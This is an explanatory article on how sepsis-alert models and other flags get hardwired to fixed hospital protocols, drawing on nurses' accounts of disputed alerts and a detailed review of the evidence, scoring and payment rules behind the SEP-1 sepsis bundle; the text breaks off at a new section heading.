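# What happens when model outputs are hardwired to rigid action protocols

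## What does it mean to hardwire a model's output to an action?

Many automated systems turn data into a flag, a yes-or-no signal that appears when a model's score crosses a set threshold or a simple rule's conditions are met. Often the flag starts an action protocol, a predetermined set of steps that staff or software must carry out. A flag is hardwired to its protocol when those steps begin by default, without anyone having to judge whether they suit the case. Hospitals are the best-documented example. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, hundreds of hospitals use programs that watch patients' vital signs, flag emergencies and "trigger step-by-step action plans for care". The most relevant emergency here is sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection.

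In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes dealing with such a flag while helping in the emergency department. An ambulance had just brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis while Hart was still hearing the crew's report. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the flag, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

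This account comes from one witness. A hospital spokesperson could not comment on a specific case but said that AI supports the judgment of its care teams and does not supersede it. In an earlier Associated Press version, which appears in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the doctor's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluid, with no mention of dopamine. Both versions could be true. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) relies only on the Scientific American article and gives neither the date of the event nor the name of the software's maker. Because the woman never received the full dose, nobody can show that it would have hurt her. The case is still useful because its mechanism is unusually easy to see.

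The physiology of sepsis and kidney failure explains both the order and the refusal. Biesack's *Beyond the Alert* (2026) attributes more than 1.7 million US hospitalisations to sepsis. Sepsis kills about 350,000 people a year in the United States and 10 million worldwide, according to Gabriel Wardi, the hospital's medical director for sepsis, in UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. In sepsis the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs stop getting enough blood. Fluid given into a vein refills the circulation, and healthy kidneys later pass the surplus as urine, which failed kidneys cannot do. A dialysis machine does part of their work by cleaning the blood and removing water, but sessions may be days apart, and extra fluid has few ways out between them. Fluid can then build up beyond what the heart and kidneys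 can handle, which is called fluid overload, and it can fill the lungs. How often the standard dose causes overload in dialysis patients who really have sepsis is disputed.

### The pipeline, step by step

Between the patient and the drip there are seven steps.

1. Staff and devices enter data: vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, medical history. The sepsis model that Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes, in use at UC San Diego, reads more than 150 variables per patient.
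2. A model turns the data into a score, roughly an estimate of the patient's risk of sepsis.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold. People chose that threshold, but they chose it earlier and for all patients at once.
4. If the score is over the line, a flag appears on a screen or a phone.
5. The flag calls up a protocol, which a committee wrote, again in advance.
6. A person or a device carries out the action.
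7. The record system stores what happened, and managers or auditors can later compare it with what the protocol prescribed.

Hardwiring a model's output to an action removes two chances to exercise judgment about the individual patient. After the flag, no one asks whether it is believable, and before the action, no one asks whether the action fits. People can still exercise judgment at the start, when they decide what to look for and what to chart. A reviewer can also do so at the end, but too late for that patient. Scoring and thresholding leave judgment out by design, since their purpose is to treat similar numbers the same way.

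Those gaps matter because people at the bedside can notice things the model has no data on. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse the electronic record, which leaves out details like how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart found the catheter by looking. It is unclear whether the hospital's record already listed the woman's kidney failure. If it did, software could have checked for it, but otherwise someone in the room had to notice it.

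The record made at the end also affects the decision, because staff know that somebody may read it. Under a 2015 UCLA Health nursing protocol, *Inpatient Adult Sepsis Assessments HS*, if a doctor declines to order the fluid for a patient in septic shock (sepsis with very low blood pressure or other signs of failing circulation), the nurse enters the doctor's name and reasons in the chart. A doctor who orders the fluid doesn't have to explain why. The nurse also files an event report if the first antibiotic comes more than an hour after a positive assessment, but the protocol has no matching report for fluid that a patient could not tolerate. Each requirement is sensible alone, but together they make it easier to order treatment than to withhold it.

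### Four degrees of coupling

The useful test of how tightly a flag is tied to an action is what happens if nobody makes a new decision. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in computer operations, ranks systems by the strongest thing they do "without a new human decision", regardless of the model's size or fluency. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a similar four-level scale, from full human control to a human "out of the loop". Four levels are also enough for classifying flags this way.

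The loosest link between a model's output and an action is a notification. The UC San Diego model, for example, notifies emergency nurses, who can pass the notice to a doctor, and nothing further happens unless the nurses act.

When the link between output and action is tighter, a flag prompts staff to assess the patient. Becker's Hospital Review describes SPOT, a tool at the hospital chain HCA Healthcare that sends alerts to clinicians' phones. The clinicians then assess the patient and begin treatment only if they confirm sepsis. Such assessments take staff time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and hospital policy makes bedside staff evaluate every one.

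In a still tighter arrangement, the flag starts the protocol unless someone objects. Hart says his emergency department worked this way. The process of giving the fluid had already started, and stopping it required an override, which is a person's decision to stop or change what the protocol prescribes.

In the tightest form of hardwiring, the model's flag triggers the action by itself. Scientific American mentions systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. Outside medicine, the *Guideline* gives the example of an email spam filter, which it classes as supervised automation only if people can reverse the result afterwards.

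From here on, "hardwired" describes a flag that starts its protocol unless someone objects, or that acts by itself. One flag can lead to several actions, though, so the label applies to each action separately. In Boston Medical Center's *Nurse Initiated Protocol* (2016), the emergency nurse draws blood for tests and places an intravenous line immediately, but has to ask a doctor for fluid and antibiotics. UCLA's protocol divides the steps similarly. In both, the lower-risk actions start at once and the riskier ones require an order.

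An automatic action can be a call for human judgment. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically activates a rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. Once there, the team can still decide what the patient needs.

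### Rules, instructions and targets

Hardwiring an output to an action doesn't require software. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital's *Emergency Department Registered Nurse Standardized Procedures and Protocols Manual*, in a marked-up revision from 2021, includes a severe sepsis protocol that begins when a nurse suspects an infection and counts two abnormal signs from a short list, such as a fast pulse or a fever. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is also below 90, or a blood test for lactate reads above 3, the nurse notifies the charge nurse and a provider and gives 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. This is the fixed fluid dose of the sepsis bundle, a group of treatment steps that hospitals try to deliver together within a time limit. A 70-kilogram patient, for example, would receive 2.1 litres over about an hour at the manual's rate.

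The sepsis protocol lists "None" under "Exclusions". In the same manual, the protocols for altered mental status, kidney stones, sickle cell crisis, and vomiting and diarrhoea exclude patients with a history of heart failure or kidney failure from a smaller, one-litre dose. So the hospital knew of the exception, a case in which the flag may be right but the standard action is wrong or needs changing. It may have left the exception out on purpose because it judged that septic patients with collapsing blood pressure need the fluid whatever their history, but the manual gives no reason. According to the manual's introduction, nobody can anticipate every clinical situation, and nurses are expected to consult the attending physician when their judgment calls for it. That general permission is weaker than it looks when the page in front of the nurse lists a dose and no exclusions.

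Staff and management can also disagree about whether a flag is hardwired. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert for a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center replied that such steps are recommended, not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Both sides may have been sincere, but the patient's care depended on how Beebe understood the rules.

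Only unions seem to have asked how common her reading is. National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24 percent said that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024) reports that in the union's 2024 survey of 2,300 members, 29 percent said they could not override the software's classifications when they disagreed. The union campaigns against these systems and asked nurses about their experience of the rules, so the figures are poor evidence of what hospital policies permit. They are better evidence that many nurses believe they are not free to override the software, and that belief is enough to make a flag binding in practice.

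Performance targets affect treatment indirectly. UCLA took its sepsis criteria partly from the specifications for SEP-1, the US Medicare quality measure that scores hospitals on completing the sepsis bundle, and partly from a Medicaid incentive plan. A hospital that answers for its completion rate has a reason to make the bundle the default, and a nurse or doctor who departs from it then has to explain why. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Here, the flag meant that Hart needed a reason not to give two litres of fluid, whereas a clinician would otherwise have needed a reason to give it.

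### Wrong flags and wrong actions

Different things failed in Beebe's case and Hart's, although the cases look alike and the press tends to report them together. Beebe's patient did not have sepsis, according to the test, so the flag was wrong and everything done in response was wasted. Hart objected to the fluid. Neither account establishes whether the woman in his case had sepsis, but his argument did not depend on it. She might have been exactly as ill as the model estimated and still have been the wrong person to receive a large, fast dose. An audit of the model's accuracy would count a correct flag as a success even if the action that followed was wrong.

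More data or a better model reduces wrong flags but does not, by itself, fix the protocol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 100 patients a month, 40 of them have sepsis, and one in ten septic patients cannot safely take the standard dose. If staff always follow the protocol, they treat 60 people for a disease they do not have and give 4 septic patients the wrong treatment. The hospital then buys a better model, which also flags 100 patients, of whom 80 have sepsis. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the condition, has doubled. Wrong flags fall from 60 to 20, while wrong actions after a right flag rise from 4 to 8. The hospital should still want the better model, but it should expect a larger share of the remaining errors to be wrong actions after right flags, which the model's accuracy figures do not measure.

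### Why designers choose fixed protocols

There are good reasons for these protocols, and the first is speed. Sepsis can kill within hours, and patients in a busy emergency department have to wait. The stated purpose of San Francisco's manual is to expedite care by letting nurses begin basic treatment before a doctor has written an order. Under UCLA's protocol, nurses are not to delay the first antibiotic or the fluid for laboratory results. A required pause for judgment delays treatment by minutes in every case, including the many in which the standard treatment was right.

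Fixed steps also help keep staff from forgetting parts of a patient's care. *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, a case study from the AI company Mednition hosted by the American Hospital Association, describes a California hospital whose compliance with the sepsis care measure SEP-1 rose from 54 to 90 percent after it combined a triage model with a nurse-led protocol. Vendors have good reason to publicize their best results, and the compliance rate shows how often staff completed the required steps, which doesn't establish that patients did better. Still, the size of the increase suggests that staff had been leaving out steps they could have done.

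With fixed steps, patients who arrive at four in the morning or describe their symptoms badly also get the same care as anyone else, regardless of how experienced the staff on shift are. This holds only as far as the flag is fair, and Obermeyer's research has found racial bias in some algorithms that hospitals use. Fixed steps are also easy to audit, because checking a chart to see whether a nurse gave 30 millilitres per kilogram is much easier than judging the quality of the nurse's thinking.

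Models can also make care less rigid by sparing some patients a fixed treatment. The University of California, describing its hospitals' use of AI, quotes a nurse who recalls when every emergency patient was subject to the labour-intensive sepsis protocol. The nurse says a model now helps to screen out those at no serious risk.

The most favourable recent result for tight coupling comes from the rapid response study at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality was 18 percent lower with the automated alerts. This is an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of it. The result also supports summoning clinicians quickly much more than it supports fixing in advance what they do when they arrive.

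## What does the sepsis bundle require, and does completing it save lives?

The sepsis bundle began as advice to doctors. Over about twenty years it became a list of steps that Medicare scores and ties to hospitals' pay. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a review of the field, traces the advice to a trial that Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published in 2001. They randomly assigned emergency patients with severe sepsis or septic shock to standard care or to six hours of early goal-directed therapy, in which staff used treatments such as fluid, blood transfusions and heart-stimulating drugs to bring measurements of the circulation to set targets. With the protocol 30.5 percent of patients died, against 46.5 percent with standard care. ("Severe sepsis" is the older name, which SEP-1 keeps, for what most doctors now simply call sepsis.)

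Three medical organisations founded the Surviving Sepsis Campaign in 2002 to cut sepsis deaths by a quarter within five years, and its first guidelines, in 2004, included Rivers's therapy. Published guidelines seldom change what clinicians do, according to *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, so the campaign worked with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement to turn its advice into two bundles, one for the first 6 hours and one for the first 24. In an early study of 101 patients, *The impact of compliance with 6-hour and 24-hour sepsis bundles*, 23 percent died after receiving the whole 6-hour bundle and 49 percent after missing any part of it. The fluid step in that study was half a litre for a patient with low blood pressure, roughly a quarter of today's fixed dose for a 70-kilogram patient.

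In 2014 and 2015, three large randomised trials compared the strict protocol with usual hospital care at the time: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in the United Kingdom. None found an advantage for the protocol. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that the patients in these trials were less severely ill. Ordinary care may also have improved since 2001, partly because of the campaign.

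MDedge's *The 1-hour sepsis bundle is serious* recounts how Rory Staunton, a healthy 12-year-old, died of septic shock in New York in 2012, and how the state made sepsis protocols compulsory in 2014. Medicare followed with a national measure, SEP-1, in 2015. Its first version came from the campaign's 2012 bundles, which still drew on the 2001 trial, so it was introduced just as newer trials were undermining the strategy behind it.

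At first, hospitals lost Medicare money only if they failed to report their SEP-1 results. In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced that the results themselves would also affect payment. It did this by adding SEP-1 to the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, according to Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. That programme withholds 2 percent of each participating hospital's base payments and redistributes the full amount according to performance (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). A hypothetical hospital with $100 million in base payments would have $2 million at stake, though SEP-1 is only one of several measures that determine how much it gets back. The July 2026 summary lists changes to five mortality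 measures in the programme and none to SEP-1, so the bundle still appears to affect payment. In a separate programme, CMS is adding a measure of how often sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, which will affect payments from fiscal 2030.

### Seven steps and one score

A case falls under SEP-1 when the chart shows a suspected infection, at least two general signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast pulse) and a newly failing organ, all within six hours. The moment the last of these appears is "time zero", and every deadline runs from it. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, set out the steps. Four have to happen within three hours:

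1. Measure lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.
2. Take blood cultures, which show whether bacteria are growing in the blood, before giving antibiotics.
3. Give broad-spectrum antibiotics.
4. Give the fixed fluid dose of 30 millilitres per kilogram, if blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4 millimoles per litre.

Three more have a limit of six hours:

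5. Measure lactate again, if the first result was above 2.
6. Start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by tightening the blood vessels, if pressure stays low after the fluid.
7. For patients in septic shock, examine the circulation again and record the result.

SEP-1 scoring is all-or-nothing, so a case fails if any step is missed, although a doctor can document why a patient should have less fluid. Hospital staff review up to 20 cases a month and may stop reading a chart at the first failed step.

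All-or-nothing scoring makes good care look worse than it is. If a hospital does each of the seven steps 95 percent of the time, and misses are independent of one another, it completes the full bundle in 0.95⁷ of cases, or 70 percent. At 90 percent per step, the figure is 48 percent. The steps aren't independent in practice, since a nurse who suspects sepsis tends to do several of them together, but the effect still appears in real data. *Characteristics, management, and in-hospital mortality among patients with severe sepsis* reports that staff in 59 Japanese intensive care units measured lactate in 96.9 percent of patients, took cultures before antibiotics in 92.0 percent, gave antibiotics in 83.5 percent and gave the fluid in 76.3 percent of those who qualified. They completed all four steps in 64.3 percent. Compliance with the older 6-hour bundle was only 3.5 percent, although staff both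 used vasopressors and repeated the lactate test in 83.1 percent of the patients who needed both. Almost every case failed because of the bundle's other items, such as measuring the pressure in a central vein.

Most failures are near misses. In *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality*, Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues (2020) checked whether patients at four University of California hospitals received six of the bundle's steps. Among patients who already had sepsis in the emergency department and whose care failed the measure, 65 percent had received five of the six. The measure records the same failure whether a patient missed a second lactate test or never got antibiotics.

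The scoring also penalises hospitals for having sicker patients. Someone with normal blood pressure and a normal lactate result needs only the first three steps, and a hospital that does each step 95 percent of the time will fail the measure for about 14 percent of such patients. A patient in shock may need all seven steps, and the same hospital will fail the measure for about 30 percent of these patients, even though it does each step just as reliably.

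Nguyen and colleagues put mean hospital compliance at about 49 percent, with wide differences between hospitals. Rhee and colleagues cite a higher Medicare figure of about 60 percent nationally in 2023. Small differences between hospitals mean little in either case, because reviewers often disagree about time zero, the moment the clock starts, and so can disagree about whether antibiotics were late. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier study in three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on time zero in only 36 percent of cases, and their pass rates differed substantially.

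### What the studies of compliance found

Hospitals could tolerate a noisy score if completing the bundle clearly saved lives. Ford and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 for evidence that it does and found 17 studies of bundles similar enough to SEP-1 to include, covering more than 700,000 patients. All 17 were observational, meaning that researchers examined care already given rather than assigning the bundle at random. Twelve compared patients who received the complete bundle with patients who did not. Five of those found fewer deaths with the bundle, at least in some group of patients, and seven found no clear difference. The other five studies compared deaths before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1, and only one found an improvement. The reviewers judged that none of the 17 had a low risk of bias, rated the overall evidence as low in certainty, and urged CMS to reconsider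 tying payment to the measure.

Counting studies for and against the bundle is a crude way to judge it. Of the five favourable studies, one followed 164 patients in a single Indonesian hospital, did not adjust for how ill they were, and counted deaths only up to 48 hours. A second, from one American hospital, also made no adjustment and found a benefit only in patients with septic shock. A third, from 12 hospitals, found a large benefit in patients without shock and no clear benefit in patients with it. A fourth, from one South Korean hospital, included only patients in shock and found lower odds of death. These studies all found a benefit, but they disagree about which patients get it.

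The standard for rating bias was strict, though. A study lost the "low risk" label if it fell short on a single item, and three of the most careful studies lost it only because they didn't describe how much data was missing. One of these was the fifth favourable study, *Effects of Compliance with the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (Townsend, Phillips and colleagues, 2022). Ford and colleagues call it the most compelling study so far in support of SEP-1. Rivers, who led the 2001 trial, is a co-author.

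Townsend and colleagues analyzed the results that 3,241 hospitals reported to Medicare between October 2015 and March 2017. Of the patients who received the whole bundle, 21.7 percent died within 30 days, compared with 30.3 percent of the others, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers then paired each patient who got the full bundle with one who did not but who had a similar chance of getting it, based on recorded illnesses and test results. The gap shrank to 5.7 points, and to 4.1 points with a stricter match, which is still a very large benefit for a hospital treatment.

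Ford and colleagues object that even after matching, patients whose care failed the measure were much more likely to be in septic shock. When the analysis covered only patients in shock, the advantage disappeared, with 38 percent dying with the complete 6-hour bundle and 35 percent without it. The reviewers take this as a sign that severity explains part of the main result. It could also mean that the 6-hour steps do little for patients in shock while the earlier steps help others, and the published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

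The other large studies found no clear benefit. Baghdadi and colleagues applied a similar matching method to 6,404 cases in adults of all ages and found that the death rate was 0.1 percentage points higher when the bundle was completed. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.4 points fewer deaths to 2.6 points more. That excludes a benefit as large as Townsend's in those hospitals, but not a benefit of one point, which would save about 8,500 lives if it applied to half of the country's 1.7 million yearly cases. The same researchers also studied single steps and linked early antibiotics to 3.8 points fewer deaths. For fluid, the estimate was 0.6 points fewer, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

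A study by Dierkes and colleagues, summarised by Ford and colleagues, compared hospitals instead of patients. It tested whether deaths were lower where compliance was higher, using data on 252,599 Medicare patients in 537 hospitals. After adjustment for factors such as nurse staffing, the odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.00. (An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of death, and 1 means no difference.) The study found almost no effect in a Medicare population about as large as Townsend's. A hospital's average compliance is a poor guide to what any particular patient received, but comparing hospitals avoids the problem that within a hospital the most difficult patients are the most likely to have a step missed.

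Two further studies examined whether deaths changed when SEP-1 began. Both used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether later results depart from it. Barbash and colleagues followed 51,810 patients in 11 hospitals. Two years after the measure began, mortality was within 0.1 percentage points of the level projected from the earlier trend. Ford and colleagues also report these results.

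The second was much larger. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients in 114 hospitals and tried to avoid a bias that makes bundles look more effective in many studies. Hospitals that introduce a bundle usually also train staff to spot sepsis earlier. The staff then find milder cases, which would mostly have survived anyway, so the death rate among "sepsis patients" falls even if treatment is no better. To avoid this, the researchers identified patients by the same vital signs, laboratory results and culture orders throughout, whatever diagnosis the doctors had recorded. Lactate testing rose from 55 percent of patients in late 2013 to 77 percent in late 2017, but the share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3 percent before SEP-1 and 20.4 percent after.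 Counting only hospital deaths would have shown an improvement, from 14.0 to 13.2 percent, but hospice discharges rose by about as much.

These two results are stronger evidence against the mandate than against the treatments. Rhee and colleagues found that broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising and that SEP-1 did not speed it up. If the measure mainly led to more lactate tests, we should not expect it to reduce deaths, and the results are weak evidence about how early antibiotics affect the patients who get them.

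### How severity distorts the comparison

A bundle that has no effect can appear to save lives if staff complete it more often for patients who are already less likely to die. In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 straightforward patients, of whom 10 percent die with or without the bundle, and 1,000 complicated patients, of whom 30 percent die with or without it. Staff complete the bundle for 700 of the straightforward patients and 400 of the complicated ones. Of the 1,100 patients with a complete bundle, 190 (70 + 120) die, or 17 percent. Of the other 900, 210 (30 + 180) die, or 23 percent. This difference makes the bundle appear to prevent six deaths per 100 patients.

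Matching and adjustment can remove this distortion only for differences that appear in the data. Rhee and colleagues therefore had clinicians read the full charts of 590 patients from four academic hospitals to look for differences that ordinary databases miss. Patients whose care failed the measure were more likely to have no fever or chills, to arrive confused, to need a procedure such as the insertion of a breathing tube, or to have another acute illness at the same time. All of these can delay diagnosis or interfere with treatment, and several are also associated with a higher risk of death.

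The researchers then added this information in stages. Before any adjustment for the patients' condition, the odds ratio for death with complete care was 0.60, a clear benefit. Adjusting for age and long-term illness raised it to 0.71, and adding the source of infection didn't change it. Adding severity on arrival raised it to 0.86, and adding the details from the charts raised it to 1.08, slightly on the side of harm. Townsend's estimate also shrank each time the matching became stricter, from 8.6 points to 5.7 to 4.1. The data behind that study lack most of what the chart reviewers found, so nobody knows what the estimate would be after adjusting for it.

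The final interval in the chart study ran from 0.61 to 1.91, though, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. The estimate changed substantially only for patients without shock. For patients in shock, it was 0.52 at the start and 0.53 at the end, which could reflect a real benefit that the sample was too small to confirm. The researchers consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock.

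Severity can also distort the result in the opposite direction, making the bundle look harmful. *Resuscitation in the First 3 Hours of Sepsis-Induced Hypotension Varies by Patient* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers 977 patients in 34 academic medical centres whose blood pressure had dropped because of sepsis. Of those who received the complete 3-hour bundle, 35.7 percent died in hospital, compared with 24.8 percent of the rest. But the patients who received it were already sicker, with more organ failure and higher lactate. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.72, which favours the bundle, but the interval of 0.47 to 1.10 included no difference.

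The definition of compliance explains part of the reversal. The researchers used the campaign's 2016 bundle and counted a patient as compliant if staff started vasopressors within three hours, even without the full fluid dose. Staff start vasopressors when a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, so this definition put very ill patients in the compliant group. Many patients in the noncompliant group were less severely ill and recovered with less fluid than the bundle prescribes. Patients on dialysis had about half the odds of getting the complete bundle, which suggests that many clinicians share Hart's hesitation about fluid. The adjusted figure is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues adjusted for later events, such as mechanical ventilation, that early treatment may have influenced. Adjusting for a consequence of treatment can hide some of the treatment's effect.

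Clinicians seem to hurry when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, and to miss steps when a patient is confused, has no fever and may also be having a heart attack. A study's unadjusted results can therefore make the bundle look dangerous or life-saving, depending on which kind of patient is more common in it.

### New York and the case for mandates

The strongest evidence for compulsory sepsis care comes from New York. The state reports each hospital's compliance and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, every year, and MDedge notes that higher compliance goes with better survival in those data too. The best-known New York study, which Ford and colleagues describe, was narrower. It included only patients who had received the complete bundle within 12 hours, and found that mortality among them rose with each hour of delay.

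This design avoids some of the problems with comparing complete and incomplete care, because every patient eventually received the same things. But judging the bundle itself requires a comparison with patients who never completed it, and Ford and colleagues point out that the study excluded them and so had no true control group. The results support doing the steps early if they are done at all, though patients who were hard to diagnose, and so were diagnosed latest, may still account for some of the gradient. New York's bundle also allows six hours for the fluid, while SEP-1 allows three, which is why the 2025 review excluded the state's results.

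New York publishes deaths alongside compliance, while SEP-1 reports no patient outcomes. This gives New York's rules one clear advantage, because a hospital that learned to complete the checklist without saving lives would eventually stand out.

Steven Simpson, an intensive care physician and past president of the American College of Chest Physicians, defended SEP-1 against its critics in The Hospitalist, when hospitals still lost money only for failing to report. He argued that most physicians would call the steps standard care and that the deadlines are generous, since a patient in shock would be disappointed if the doctor took six hours to come back. From Townsend's stricter comparison, 22.2 percent mortality against 26.3, he calculated that complete care for everyone would prevent 14,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. He also wrote that before SEP-1, many if not most American hospitals had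 no particular strategy for sepsis.

A measure can do good by making hospitals reorganise, even if the steps it scores are imperfect, and a comparison of patients within hospitals that have already reorganised would miss this. But the before-and-after studies should have detected this benefit, unless it came before 2015 or took longer than two years to appear. The estimate of 14,000 lives is weaker, because it treats the whole difference between the matched groups as the effect of the bundle.

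Simpson also answered the complaint that the evidence is only observational. The usual grading system almost automatically rates such studies as low in certainty. He argued that the trial needed to settle the matter would be unethical, because it would assign some septic patients to late antibiotics. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning people to smoke for decades.

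This argument is convincing for antibiotics, but not for the whole bundle. Researchers have randomly assigned septic patients to larger and smaller volumes of fluid, and this wasn't considered unethical. Bundles have been tested too. Ford and colleagues mention a trial in which 23 emergency departments in France and Spain switched to a one-hour sepsis bundle at different, randomly chosen times. It found no survival benefit over usual care. The one-hour bundle is stricter than SEP-1 and the usual care was European, so the trial doesn't settle whether SEP-1 saves lives in American hospitals, but it shows that a randomized trial could.

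So far SEP-1's defenders have prevailed with the bodies that oversee it. The American College of Emergency Physicians, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and several smaller societies appealed when the National Quality Forum, which reviewed such measures for Medicare, renewed its endorsement of SEP-1 in 2021. The appeals board voted 5–0 against them, according to another article by supporters, published in MDedge. In October 2023 the infectious disease society and five other organisations asked Medicare to retire SEP-1 and measure outcomes instead. Simpson responded to the idea of measuring outcomes by asking how low the death rate should be. The question is fair, because comparing hospitals by deaths requires the same adjustment for severity that has caused so much trouble in the research.

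### How a suggestion becomes a score

The current Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline (2026) allows for far more uncertainty than a pass-or-fail measure can. It separates what the panel "recommends" from what it only "suggests" and grades the evidence behind each statement. A suggestion is a weak recommendation, which the panel thinks is right for most patients but expects clinicians to depart from for some.

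The panel suggests a fixed fluid dose of at least 30 millilitres per kilogram in the first three hours for patients in septic shock, or whose organs are getting too little blood, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. In its remarks, the panel asks clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the first volume, and to reassess often to avoid giving too little or too much. For patients with a body mass index above 30, it bases the dose on adjusted or ideal weight instead of actual weight. If circulation is still poor after the full dose, the panel has no preference between giving fluid freely and restricting it.

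The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's support for the other steps in SEP-1 also varies in strength. It recommends taking blood cultures, ideally before antibiotics, and giving antibiotics immediately to patients with possible shock or with probable or definite sepsis. It only suggests the first lactate test, the repeat tests, and vasopressors for blood pressure that stays low after fluid. If sepsis is merely possible and there is no shock, it suggests a quick investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests withholding antibiotics and watching the patient closely. The Campaign's panel made its recommendation for immediate antibiotics a strong one, presumably because a wrong delay can be fatal, even though it rates the evidence on their timing as very low in certainty.

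The guideline recommends that hospitals run sepsis improvement programmes with screening and standard treatment procedures, although it rates the evidence for the procedures as very low quality. It also suggests a "code sepsis" or "sepsis huddle", in which a team gathers at the bedside after a positive screen to discuss the diagnosis and speed up treatment.

The guideline's qualifications tend to disappear before it reaches the bedside, and the first can be lost when it is summarized. The campaign recommended the fluid dose in 2016 and downgraded it to a suggestion in 2021, as Chen and colleagues note. Yet an American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summary of the 2021 guideline states that the dose "is recommended within the first three hours" and that failing to give it increases mortality.

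Measuring compliance leaves even less room for clinical judgment. A reviewer can check a chart for whether a patient received 2.1 litres of fluid by a certain time more easily than for whether the clinician properly considered the patient's heart. Reviewers therefore judge care by the volume given, and the remark about individual patients is reduced to a line of documentation. All-or-nothing scoring also gives every step the same weight. Baghdadi and colleagues argued that a case with late or missing antibiotics should not count the same as one with a missing second lactate test, but SEP-1 counts both as failures.

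The scoring directs effort towards the steps with weaker evidence. In the charts that Rhee and colleagues examined, the fluid dose was the most common reason for failing the measure, at 31 percent of failures, followed by the repeat lactate test at about 20 percent. Late antibiotics accounted for 16.5 percent. A hospital that wants a better score therefore has the most to gain by pressing staff about fluid, even though the evidence for it is weak and some patients tolerate it badly. It has less to gain by pressing them about antibiotics, which have the best evidence of saving lives. Managers may focus on fluid without believing it matters more, simply because it is the step most often missed.

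Finally, the hospital writes the target into its own procedures. The San Francisco nursing manual, which lists "None" under exclusions, shows how a suggestion can reach nurses as a default with no exceptions. Tying the score to pay makes such a default harder to question. Nguyen, who also worked on Townsend's favourable study, warns with colleagues that turning care pathways into performance measures can encourage "checklist behavior" where the evidence for particular steps is uncertain or patients vary widely.

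It can still make sense to measure how often hospitals follow a weak recommendation. If most patients in shock should get the full dose, a hospital that gives it to 20 percent of them probably has a problem its managers should know about. But if some patients should get less, the right rate is below 100 percent. Nobody knows how far below, and a hospital at the right rate could score worse than one that exceeds it.

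## Who can be harmed by a fixed dose of fluid?

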